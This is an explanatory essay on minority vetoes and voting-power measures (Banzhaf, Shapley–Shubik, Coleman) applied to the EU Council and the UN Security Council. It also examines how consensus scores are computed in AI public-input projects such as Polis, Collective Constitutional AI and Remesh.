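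Hamilton thought that a minority veto lets the smaller number rule the greater, because public business has to go forward and a majority that needs a stubborn minority's consent must do what the minority wants. He expected delays, intrigue and "contemptible compromises of the public good", and considered even those compromises lucky, since some questions allow none. People can divide money in any proportion, but a norm that permits something can't always be changed to permit it only partly, so drafters may have to offer the minority an exception, or support for some other change.

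Hamilton also worried about bribery. If a country needed two thirds of all votes to make peace, an ally that wanted the war to continue would have to corrupt fewer people than if a simple majority sufficed. The blocking share is the smallest share of the population that an outsider would have to win over to prevent a change. With ten equal groups, an outsider who profits from the existing norms needs only 5% of the population, as long as those people all belong to the same group.

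Without a veto, the small group can lose by a change it never accepted. In the example, simple majority takes 200 points from ten people without their consent. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that Buchanan objected to any rule short of unanimity because it lets some people impose losses on others who never agreed. Now suppose the change would take 100 points from each of the ten. Their total loss of 1,000 would exceed everyone else's gain of 900, so the change would do more harm than good. A majority vote would still pass it by 90 to 10, because it ignores how much each person stands to lose. With a veto, the ten can refuse any offer below 1,000, which is more than the others would gain from the change. By demanding a concession, the ten make the strength of their interest count in the decision. Calhoun hoped for something like this when he argued that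 the need to agree would make the interests compromise.

Buchanan and Tullock accept part of both arguments. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, they separate the costs that other people's decisions impose on a person from the costs of reaching a decision. If bargaining cost nothing, requiring everyone's consent would be the best rule. But they also count a failure to act as a cost when joint action would have made people better off, so a veto that blocks a useful change harms those who would have gained from it, even though it takes nothing from them.

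Which argument applies depends on whether the other groups can tell a real loss from an exaggerated one. A veto gives a group that would lose nothing the same power to hold out as one that would lose a great deal.

The reply has a further weakness when groups decide by majority. Six of the ten people in the small group have to vote yes. If four people would bear nearly all of the loss, the drafters can win the group's consent by offering the other six a modest concession and giving nothing to the four with the most intense interests.

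## How to measure who gains and who loses voting power

A blocking share measures what a group of voters can do together, but neither it nor the number of votes a voter holds measures how much her own vote matters. From 1958 to 1972, the six states of the European Economic Community cast 17 votes in their Council of Ministers, and a decision needed 12. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg had a quarter of Germany's votes with about one two-hundredth of its population, but its vote could never change a result, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) point out in *Voting in the European Union*. The other states all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a difference.

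Measures of voting power therefore count how often a vote changes the outcome. Three of them matter for concurrence rules.

### Three measures on a committee of three

Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, use a committee in which A has four votes, B has two and C has one. If a proposal needs five votes, it passes when A and at least one other member vote yes.

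The sociologist James Coleman defined a committee's power to act as the share of all possible yes-no vote patterns in which a proposal passes. The committee's three voters can vote in eight ways, and the proposal passes in three of them (when A and B, A and C, or all three vote yes), so its power to act is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The Banzhaf measure is the chance that a voter's choice decides the outcome when all the others vote by coin flip. B and C can vote in four ways, and A's vote decides the outcome in all of them except when both vote no, so A's measure is 3/4. B's vote decides the outcome only if A votes yes and C votes no, so B's measure is 1/4, and by the same reasoning so is C's. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose devised this measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965.

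A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that they complete a winning side when voters join the yes side one at a time in random order. Three voters can join in six orders. A completes the winning side in the four orders where A comes second or third. B does so only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

Both measures give B and C equal power, although B has twice as many votes. If the committee raises the requirement to six votes, A and B need each other's votes to pass anything, and C has no power.

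For n voters, let ω be the number of patterns in which a change passes. Let ηᵢ be the number of those passing patterns in which voter i votes yes and the change would fail without her. Then:

Power to act = ω / 2^n

Banzhaf measure of voter i = ηᵢ / 2^(n−1)

Shapley–Shubik index of voter i = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The last sum runs over every set of other voters that loses without voter i and wins with her, and s is the number of voters in the set.

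Coleman also proposed two measures for individuals. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, thinks other writers have dismissed them too quickly as variants of Banzhaf's. The power to prevent is ηᵢ/ω, the share of passing patterns that would fail if voter i switched to no. The power to initiate is ηᵢ/(2^n − ω), the share of failing patterns that would pass if voter i switched to yes. In the committee, A's power to prevent is 3/3, because nothing passes without A. A's power to initiate is 3/5, because A needs an ally to pass anything. B's values are 1/3 and 1/5.

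### What more groups do to each voter

We can now work out all of these for a concurrence rule with k groups, each of which has the same odd number of members, n, and decides by simple majority.

1. Under coin flips, each group consents with probability one half. If we reverse every vote in a group, we turn a consenting pattern into a refusing one, so there are equally many of each. All k groups consent in 1 out of 2^k patterns, which is the power to act.
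2. A member decides her own group's answer only if the other n − 1 members are tied. The chance of that is b = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n−1), or about √(2/(πn)).
3. Her group's answer matters only if all the other groups consent, which has probability 1/2^(k−1). Her Banzhaf measure is therefore b/2^(k−1).
4. If N is the total number of voters, then ηᵢ = b · 2^(N−k). The number of passing patterns is 2^(N−k), so her power to prevent is simply b.
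5. The number of failing patterns is 2^N − 2^(N−k), which equals 2^(N−k) · (2^k − 1). Her power to initiate is therefore b/(2^k − 1).

For the 945 delegates, the results are:

| Groups (k) | Delegates per group | Power to act | Banzhaf measure | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 1 in 2 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 315 | 1 in 8 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.0064 |
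| 9 | 105 | 1 in 512 | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.00015 |
| 15 | 63 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.000006 | 0.101 | 0.000003 |

Going from one group to nine triples each delegate's power to prevent a change and divides her power to initiate one by about 170. So even with equal groups, a delegate who likes the existing norms gains power, and one who wants to change them loses far more than the other gains.

With nine groups, the Banzhaf measure falls by about 99%, to 0.0003, so on its own it doesn't reveal that the power to prevent has tripled. Leech shows that the Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two Coleman measures, an average that stays close to the smaller one when they are far apart.

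The normalised Banzhaf measure, which many studies report, hides even more. It divides each voter's measure by the sum of everyone's. With equal groups, every delegate's share is 1/945 whatever the number of groups. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, warn against using these shares to compare two rules. Their example is Ireland, whose share rose when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, although its chance of deciding a vote fell.

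John Maynard Keynes saw the trade-off between preventing and initiating in 1943, while Britain and the United States were negotiating the International Monetary Fund's voting rules. The Americans wanted major decisions to require four fifths of the votes, so that the United States, with 33%, could block them. As Leech recounts, Keynes objected that the rule would limit America's power to obtain changes as much as it increased its power to stop them. The Americans got their supermajorities anyway. By Leech's calculations, at the 85% the Fund requires for special decisions, the United States has complete power to prevent and almost no power to initiate.

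Vetoes have a similar effect on the United Nations Security Council. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) finds that the Council was nearly immobilised from the start and that enlargement weakened it further. We can check this by counting the voting patterns that pass a measure, treating an abstention as a no, which is stricter than the Council's actual practice. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of 2,048 patterns passed, or 2.8%. Since the enlargement, it has needed nine votes out of fifteen, again including all five, so 848 of 32,768 pass, or 2.6%. The five vetoes alone limit the power to act to 1 in 32, or 3.1%, and the required number of votes lowers it only slightly further.

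### Small groups beside large ones

If the groups differ in size, the measures disagree about how much a member of a small group gains.

Suppose one group has 81 members, another has 9, and everyone votes by coin flip. For a member of the large group, the other 80 members tie 8.9% of the time. For a member of the small group, the other eight tie 27.3% of the time. The other group must also consent, which halves both figures and gives Banzhaf measures of 0.044 and 0.137. A member of the small group therefore has about three times the power of a member of the large one, which matches the square root of the ratio of the group sizes, nine.

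The Shapley–Shubik ratio is nine. If all 90 people join in random order, the large group consents when its 41st member joins, and the small group when its 5th does. The later of these two people is the deciding voter. Both are the middle members of their groups, so reversing the order keeps them in the middle but switches which of them comes later. Each group therefore supplies the deciding voter in exactly half of all orders, and its members share half of the total power. The index is 1/18 for each person in the small group and 1/162 for each person in the large one.

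The gap becomes extreme when one person forms a group beside two groups of 1,001 members each. In a random joining order, each large group almost always reaches a majority close to the halfway point, so the single person completes the winning side if she joins in roughly the second half. This gives her about half of all the Shapley–Shubik power, some 1,900 times as much as anyone else. Her Banzhaf measure is 1/4, the chance that both large groups consent, which is about 40 times anyone else's. Each additional large group would halve her Banzhaf measure but leave her Shapley–Shubik index near one half.

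Petróczy and Csató explain the difference with two probability models that Philip Straffin proposed in 1977. The Banzhaf measure treats voters as independent. The Shapley–Shubik index is a voter's chance of deciding the outcome if all voters have the same probability of voting yes on a given proposal, and that probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Under the second model, two large groups nearly always give the same answer, which is an extreme case of groups moving together, so the single person usually faces either two consents or two refusals.

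The two measures were also designed to capture different kinds of power. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish influence over the outcome, which Penrose and Banzhaf measured, from the expected share of a prize that the winners divide, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had in mind. Leech explains that Coleman rejected the second idea for most collective decisions because he thought a decision usually leads to an action whose consequences for each member are already fixed, leaving nothing to divide. That reasoning fits a vote on a finished draft of a norm, but it fits less well while the drafters are still offering concessions to holdouts, because a group that can set terms for its consent is competing for something like a prize.

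Neither measure handles vetoes very well. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) sets out five conditions that a measure should satisfy when some voters can block a decision alone. The Banzhaf measure fails four of them and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. For example, if all 945 delegates must agree, each can defeat any change, yet each has a Banzhaf measure of only 1/2^944, because another delegate has almost certainly defeated the change already.

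Abizadeh and Vetta's alternative, the Recursive Measure, satisfies all five conditions. It gives partial credit to a voter who helped bring about an outcome that others would have brought about without her. When several delegates vote no under unanimity, they share the credit for the refusal equally, and each delegate's measure is about 1/945. This is a more sensible description of a group in which every delegate has a veto, but Abizadeh and Vetta chose the conditions themselves, so satisfying them is weaker evidence than passing an independent test would be.

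### The EU Council

The successor to the 1958 Council now has 27 members. Many of its decisions need a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states (15) with at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states. Without that clause, Germany, France and Italy, which together have 47% of the population, could block a decision on their own. The clause changes the outcome for only 21 of the 134 million possible vote patterns, so studies of voting power usually leave it out.

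This is a double majority, so no state has a veto. Its power to act is still low, since Petróczy and Csató find that 13.2% of voting patterns pass. The 15-state requirement alone would pass 35.1%, and the population requirement blocks nearly two thirds of those. Under a concurrence rule with each state as a group, which the Council uses for matters that need unanimity, one pattern in 134 million would pass.

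Petróczy and Csató recalculated the Shapley–Shubik indices and the power to act for population thresholds from 51% to 80% and for requirements of 11 to 20 states. Four of the combinations show how much depends on the choice:

| Population required | States required | Patterns that pass | Effect on the states' shares of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (current) | 15 | 13.2% | |
| 60% | 17 | 8.4% | Strongly favours small states |
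| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Largest loss 2.0% of a state's power (Spain) |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Largest loss 3.2% of a state's power (Germany) |

In 2023, a Franco-German working group recommended the second combination, with both thresholds at 60%. This lowers the population threshold by five points but raises the number of states required from 15 to 17, because 60% of 27 rounds up to 17. The net effect is to reduce the Council's power to act, and no population threshold in the range studied can restore it to its present level if 17 states are required. Lowering both thresholds, to 61% of the population and 14 states, increases the Council's power to act by more than half and changes no state's share by more than 3.5% of its present value.

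Small states have much more power than their share of the population. Malta has 0.12% of the population and 0.83% of the Shapley–Shubik power, while Germany has 18.59% and 17.87%. Twenty of the 27 states have a larger share of power than of population, but only a quarter of the EU's people live in them. Raising the required number of states helps the small states, and raising the required share of the population generally helps the largest. Neither change makes much difference to countries with about 4% of the population, such as Romania and the Netherlands. No combination of the two requirements that raises the Council's decisiveness above 13.2% increases the power shares of both most states and the states where most people live, so any such reform will always meet opposition from one side or the other.

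New members change how a voting rule works even if its percentages stay the same. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculate both indices for two enlargements. In the first, six Western Balkan countries join, which adds only 3.9% to the population but raises the number of states required from 15 to 19. The smallest existing members gain power and the largest lose it. Political scientists call such a gain the paradox of new members, because one would expect newcomers to dilute everybody's power.

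In the second enlargement, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine join as well. The population is 14.5% above today's, but the requirement rises by only one more state, to 20. Ukraine becomes the fifth most powerful member, and every current member has less power than it has now. Germany's normalised Banzhaf share falls from 12.2% to 10.1%.

These are shares, so the warning about Ireland applies. The average share must fall from 3.7% with 27 members to 2.8% with 36, whatever happens to anyone's influence. Similarly, a small state whose share rises in a Council of 33 may be less likely to decide a vote than before. The states requirement alone suggests this, since 35.1% of patterns meet it with 27 members, 24.3% with 33 and 30.9% with 36. The figure for 33 is the lowest because 55% of 33 is 18.15, so 19 members, or 57.6%, must agree. The population requirement can only lower these figures, so a Council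 of 33 could act on less than a quarter of patterns.

Kovács and colleagues also treat some allies as blocs that always vote together, and the two indices rank these blocs differently. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia vote as one, they rank ahead of Germany on the Banzhaf index but behind it on the Shapley–Shubik index. A bloc of Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states comes first by Banzhaf and fourth by Shapley–Shubik. France and Germany together have 18% of the power by Banzhaf and 41% by Shapley–Shubik. Quoting a single figure for a bloc's power therefore means choosing between two models of how the other states vote.

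### The dispute over coin flips

Gelman and colleagues argue that power indices, which look like mathematical definitions, depend on statistical models of voting, usually the coin-flip model. Large elections are rarely as close as that model predicts.

The error matters because it changes the estimate of how much power voters have in groups of different sizes. In a group of n voters, the chance that one vote is decisive is roughly the probability density of the vote share at one half, divided by n. If people voted by coin flip, that density would grow as √n, so the chance would fall only as 1/√n. In real elections the density hardly changes with group size, and Gelman and colleagues find that the chance falls approximately as 1/n.

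The two models lead to conflicting recommendations for the EU. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept the coin-flip calculation and propose weighting each state by the square root of its population, so that citizens of large states have no advantage over citizens of small ones. If Gelman and colleagues are right, weights proportional to population are basically fair, and square-root weights would give people in large states too little voting power.

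The coin-flip model and the 1/n rule also give different estimates of how much a member gains from being in a small group under a concurrence rule. If one group is nine times the size of another, members of the smaller group have three times as much power under the coin-flip model and nine times as much under the 1/n rule. The second figure happens to match the Shapley–Shubik ratio. For very small groups, the ratio falls between the two, because chance still has a large effect on their results. In the example with 81 and 9 people, the ratio is about 5.5 if each group's underlying support varies around an even split with a standard deviation of 10 points. An organiser who relied on the Banzhaf measure would underestimate how far the concurrence rule favours small groups.

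The power to act is even more sensitive to the assumed chance of a yes vote. With nine groups of 105, the chance of passing a change is 1 in 512, or 0.2%, if each delegate votes by coin flip. The earlier calculation gave 84% for the same groups when each delegate had a 60% chance of voting yes. The 1 in 2^k figure is therefore not a forecast of how often changes will pass.

Defenders of the indices agree that the indices are not forecasts. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish actual voting power from a priori power, which is the influence a voter has solely "by virtue of the rule". On this view, evidence about how people vote does not bear on a priori power. Leech similarly describes the equal probabilities as reflecting each member's right to vote either way, not as a claim about what members will do. Coleman also said that an analysis of the rules can help predict behaviour but can't do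 so on its own.

One good reason to measure voting power a priori, from the rule alone, is that a constitution usually outlasts the opinions of the people who adopt it. A founder who gave groups more or less power according to how they vote today would be building today's alliances into the rule. For the Council of 1958, the rule alone shows that Luxembourg had no power under any model of voting.

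The experiment in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives this side some support. People with blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, which removed most outside political influences and left mainly logrolling, the trading of votes. Two standard power indices reflected the power that the participants' votes gave them, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. But this design can't show that the indices describe electorates with parties, regions and national swings, where a 2004 paper by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found that they performed poorly.

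The reply also leaves a gap, because knowing nothing about the voters doesn't require assuming that they vote independently, each by a coin flip. The model behind the Shapley–Shubik index also assumes no knowledge of their opinions, yet under it nine groups of 105 all consent about 43% of the time, compared with 0.2% under independent coin flips. Petróczy and Csató prefer that index for the EU because they think that governments' preferences tend to be similar, which is a belief about voters that can't be derived from the rule. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) themselves call for a unified approach to a priori and actual power in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*.

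Organisers can calculate voting power under both models and rely on the results that agree. Both models give a member of the smaller group more power, and in both the power to act falls as the number of equal groups increases. Only the coin-flip model suggests that nine groups would be nearly unable to act.

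## How to read group consent from votes and samples in AI projects

The calculations so far assumed that organisers could count every group member's vote, but AI projects that consult the public rarely can. They recruit a sample, show each person only some of the proposed norms, and estimate each group's approval from the votes they receive. They then combine the groups' approval rates into one score for each norm, and the number of groups affects that score even when the groups agree.

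### The product score and the minimum score

A statement's minimum score is its approval rate in the least approving group. Its product score is the approval rates of all the groups multiplied together. If 90% of one group and 80% of another approve of a statement, its minimum score is 0.8 and its product score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The product score is also the probability that people drawn at random, one from each group, all approve.

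If everyone votes, a change passes a concurrence rule with an in-group threshold of q exactly when its minimum score is above q. The product score has no fixed threshold for each group, because high approval in one group can make up for lower approval in another. Two groups at 85% have a product of about 0.72, the same as one group at 100% and one at 72%. Since no approval rate can exceed 100%, the product is never higher than the lowest rate, so any statement with a product above one half has a majority in every group. A statement can also have a majority in every group with a much lower product, as when five groups each approve by 60% and the product is only 0.08.

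Splitting a group also affects the two scores differently. Suppose a group with 85% approval is split into two halves, each with 85% approval. The minimum score stays the same, but the product falls because a factor of 0.85 becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Adding groups therefore lowers the product even when all the groups have the same approval rate. Taking the k-th root of the product, where k is the number of groups, removes this effect by giving the geometric mean of the approval rates.

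*Community by Design* (2025) says the product score captures a crucial goal, support across opinion groups, but calls it "largely ad hoc". The criticism is fair when people compare scores from different partitions, because a score of 0.7 means something quite different with two groups than with five. When the groups are fixed, multiplication gives a reasonable ranking of statements.

### How Polis finds groups in the votes

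The product score comes from Polis, an open-source web application where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Taiwan's government used it to deliberate on how to regulate Uber, among other issues. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis* how the software calculates scores from votes.

1. It builds a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is +1, a disagree vote is −1 and a pass is 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven.
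2. It projects the matrix onto a flat map by principal components analysis, which finds the two directions in which the votes vary most. People who vote alike land close together. The filled cells pull people who voted little toward the centre, so Polis moves each person outward by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on.
3. It divides the map into opinion groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of K centres. It tries every K from 2 to 5 and prefers the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the others. A new K must come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.
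4. It estimates each group's approval of a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2). This adjustment is called smoothing.
5. It multiplies the groups' estimates together.

For example, if 45 of 50 voters in one group agree with a statement and 16 of 20 in the other, the score is 46/52 × 17/22, or 0.68. Without smoothing it would be 0.72.

The filled cells affect only the map and the clusters. The approval rates come from the votes people cast. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Someone who never saw the statement has no effect on the score.

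Polis derives the number of groups from the votes, so organisers don't choose it, and it can change during a conversation. If Polis switches from two groups to three, the group-informed consensus score of a statement with 85% approval in every group falls from 0.72 to 0.61, even if nobody has changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, warns in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score can vary significantly with the chosen groups. It acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups.

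One advantage of clustering is that it tends to put a consistently dissenting minority in its own group. As the Computational Democracy Project points out, one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. If only 10% of that group approve, the score cannot exceed 0.1. But Polis forms its clusters from votes on all the statements in a conversation, so people who object to a single statement and otherwise vote like everyone else may be scattered across the clusters, where they can't keep its score low.

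### Two opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, used Polis to choose norms for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

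Polis found two opinion groups. The product scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. If both groups approve equally, a score of 0.70 means about 84% approval in each, so the participants agreed on most statements.

The organisers fixed the number of ideas to include rather than setting a required level of consent beforehand. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, a written list of principles for training a model, then took the statements with the highest product scores until they also had 95 ideas. This put the effective cut-off at 0.723. They matched the number partly because they thought training was more likely to succeed if the new constitution was similar in length to the old one.

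Because the product cannot exceed the lowest approval rate, every selected statement had estimated approval of at least 72% in both groups. All of them would have passed a concurrence rule that required a simple majority in each group. Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The participants did not vote on the finished constitution.

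Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics. Norms chosen by group approval can therefore work in training, at least for statements on which two groups mostly agreed.

### The same cut-off with more groups

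The next table applies the project's numbers to other group counts. It assumes that every group approves of a given statement equally.

| Groups (k) | Approval needed in every group to score 0.723 | Score of a statement with the median statement's approval (84%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.17 |

The approval needed is 0.723^(1/k). With five groups, the median statement falls from 0.70 to 0.41 without losing a single supporter.

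This fall need not have changed which statements the actual project chose, because the organisers ranked them. If all groups approve each statement equally, the order of the statements is the same for any number of groups, so the organisers would have taken the same 95 ideas and the cut-off would have been 0.44. A fixed cut-off of 0.723 would have admitted only statements that scored at least 0.88 with two groups.

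When groups disagree, splitting one of them can change the ranking too. Suppose 85% of both groups approve of one statement, while 98% of the first group and 72% of the second approve of another. Multiplying the groups' approval rates puts the first statement ahead, 0.72 to 0.71. If the first group is split into two halves with the same approval rates, the second statement leads by 0.69 to 0.61, because the first group's rates now enter the product twice. The statements' minimum scores are still 85% and 72%.

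Ranking suits organisers who are writing a new constitution with a set number of places to fill. It suits amendments less well, because a proposed change to an existing norm may come up alone, with nothing to rank it against, and if several come up together, whether each one passes depends on the others. A concurrence rule has to decide each change separately, so a rule based on the product score needs a cut-off, which organisers have to recalculate whenever the number of groups changes.

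### What small samples do to the scores

Collective Constitutional AI collected 38,252 votes on 275 statements, which is at most 139 votes per statement on average, or fewer than one for every seven participants. The larger group had nearly two thirds of the participants, so a typical statement had about 90 votes there and 49 in the smaller group. If the true approval rate is 85% in both groups, the product score has a standard error of about 0.05, while the gap between the median statement and the cut-off was only 0.023. Statements near the cut-off could easily have changed places if different people had seen them.

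The minimum score has a further problem, because it always picks out the group with the worst result, and some groups get a bad result by chance. Suppose 1,000 people all vote on a statement and true support is 70% in every group. If the groups are equal in size, the expected minimum is approximately:

0.70 − cₖ · √(0.21/n)

Here n is the number of respondents per group, and cₖ is the average number of standard deviations by which the lowest of k draws from a normal distribution falls below the mean. cₖ is 0.56 for two groups and 1.87 for twenty.

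| Groups (k) | Respondents per group | Standard error of a group's approval | Expected minimum score | Chance that every group's approval is at least 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.0 points | 69% | 99% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 points | 66% | 76% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.6 points | 63% | 29% |
| 20 | 50 | 6.5 points | 58% | 1% |

With only 139 votes on a statement, the expected minimum would be 67% for two groups, 60% for five and 51% for ten.

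Larger samples help, but the number of people needed rises much faster than the number of groups. If 70% of every group agrees with a statement, organisers need votes on it from about 330 people in total with two groups, 3,550 with five and 12,400 with ten to keep the expected lowest agreement rate among the sampled groups within two points of 70%.

A simple-majority threshold is much easier to meet. With true support of 70%, all twenty groups of 50 still show a majority about 95% of the time. Sampling error matters mainly when the threshold is close to the true level of support, as a demanding threshold is likely to be.

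If the organisers leave out the smoothing and sample each group separately, sampling error makes the product score less precise without lowering it on average. For the 1,000 respondents in the table, the standard error is about 4% of the product's value with two groups and 21% with ten.

Smoothing adds its own bias by limiting how high a score can go when groups have cast few votes. It gives a group with no votes on a statement an estimate of one half, which avoids division by zero, and it keeps a single vote from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. But if a group has cast three votes on a statement, all in favour, its estimate is only 4/5, or 0.8, and five such groups give a score of 0.33. To reach 0.723, unanimous groups need at least 5 votes each when there are two groups, 8 each when there are three, 14 when there are five and 30 when there are ten.

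If 139 votes were divided among ten groups, each would have about 14, and a statement that everyone approved of would score 0.52. It would miss the cut-off because too few people had voted on it. Polis forms at most five groups, but organisers who apply its formula to their own groups can run into this problem. They can check for it by calculating the score of a unanimous vote.

### Remesh and the minimum score

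Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the minimum score to write guidelines for AI assistants. They worked with Remesh, a platform where a moderator asks a large group open questions and participants vote on one another's answers. As part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, they ran the process three times with Americans, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run involved at least 1,500 people and took about two weeks.

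On Remesh, as on Polis, nobody can vote on everything. But Remesh uses a model to predict the missing votes and includes those predictions when it calculates each group's approval. In these runs, GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest minimum scores into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers picked 7 to 15 of them. Experts and a second public dialogue helped refine the text. About 1,000 new participants then voted on the result, and these final percentages did not rely on predicted votes.

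Support for the medical guidelines was 75% overall and 70% in the least supportive demographic segment. The corresponding figures were 81% and 75% for the guidelines on conflicts, and 78% and 72% for those on vaccines.

Each participant belonged to six of the 19 segments, one each for age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. This overlap let the organisers check many kinds of groups while keeping at least 100 people in every segment. Dividing participants by all six characteristics at once would have produced 810 groups, with about one participant in each. However, combinations of characteristics had no segment of their own. If young Republican women had objected strongly, their votes would have been diluted among those of all young people, all Republicans and all women.

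The lowest segments were five or six points below overall support. Even if all 19 segments had held the same view, sampling error would have put the lowest around five points below the total, on a rough estimate of the segments' sizes. So the minimum scores alone give little evidence that any group was less favourable than the rest. The party figures for vaccines give better evidence of a difference, since 87% of Democrats supported the guidelines and 72% of Republicans did. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 15-point gap even if each party's segment had only 100 people.

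Konya and colleagues criticise the minimum score for ignoring the size of segments and for depending entirely on the least agreeable one. They propose a weighted average instead:

R = Σ wⱼaⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) · sⱼ^β

Here aⱼ is the approval rate in segment j, sⱼ is the segment's share of the population and b is the minimum score. A higher α gives more weight to the least approving segments, and a higher β gives more weight to large ones. Suppose a segment with 90% of the population has an approval rate of 90%, and a segment with the other 10% has a rate of 50%. With α at 0 and β at 1, the score is overall support, 86%. With β at 0 and a very large α, it is the minimum, 50%. With β at 0 and α at 5, it is 55%. Organisers still have to choose α and β, which means deciding how much a small group's objection should count.

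A later project used far fewer groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes dialogues held in 2024 among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The dialogues were about the conflict, not AI, but the method grew out of the earlier work on AI guidelines. The organisers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group, alongside Israelis and Palestinians, because these participants might not fully identify with either side and could have been marginalised.

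About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue. Every final statement had at least 84% support in each of the three groups, and five demands addressed to world leaders had at least 90%. The participants were all peacebuilders, so the results do not represent Israelis and Palestinians in general.

The organisers had foreseen that if they scored statements across many segments, one that bridged the main divide might fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that a single subgroup would dislike it. They therefore also accepted statements that did well under the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on X that shows notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The algorithm estimates each statement's support after removing the effect of its political slant, so no single segment can make it fail. All the participants then voted on the finished statements, with no predicted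 votes. Any project that selects statements by estimated score would benefit from a fresh vote like this, because the top statements score highly partly through luck.

### Recent uses and who decides

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* turned the approach of Collective Constitutional AI into a framework that any community can use with an open model. Members propose and vote on principles through Polis. The software finds opinion groups and keeps only the principles with high support in every group. The model then checks its draft answers against those principles. The project describes the support rule without giving a numerical cut-off or the number of groups in each community.

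Three of the communities were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison terms. Each completed a constitution, but its members made little use of the resulting chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that shared rules matter more where people can't opt out, as when a school district adopts an AI tutor or a court adopts an AI tool. A personal chatbot already adapts to its user's requests. By the same reasoning, a group most needs vetoes when its members can't opt out of the result.

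*Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of 2025, also reports a deliberation about political bias in AI systems among roughly 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives. It found "over 70% consensus" across the political groups, which was a result rather than a cut-off that proposals had to meet. If this means at least 70% approval in each of three groups, the product score could be as low as 0.34, less than half the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI.

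The organisation's Global Dialogues, which also look for agreement across divides, had over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries in six rounds during 2025. Even a sample of this size would be too small for a rule that treated each country as a group. A round of 1,700 people spread evenly over 70 countries has about 24 from each. If true support were 70% in every country, the expected measured support in the lowest country would be just under half.

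Researchers also use the minimum score to compare algorithms. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) tests methods of choosing a few opinions to represent a large discussion. It finds each selected opinion's lowest score across political groups, then uses the highest of these scores to measure consensus. One opinion that every group accepts is therefore enough for a good result, and the measure doesn't require any level of consent for the others.

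None of these projects binds an AI developer to obtain the consent of several groups before it changes a model's norms. Among the major developers' projects covered here, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes closest. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. It compared their rankings with those a model produced from the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside.

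OpenAI focused on the preferences participants shared as a whole and left disagreement among them to future research. An average of 80% could therefore hide a group that agreed much less often. A veto for each country would have been hard to operate with this sample, because about a third of the participants lived in the United States and the other countries averaged 37 participants each.

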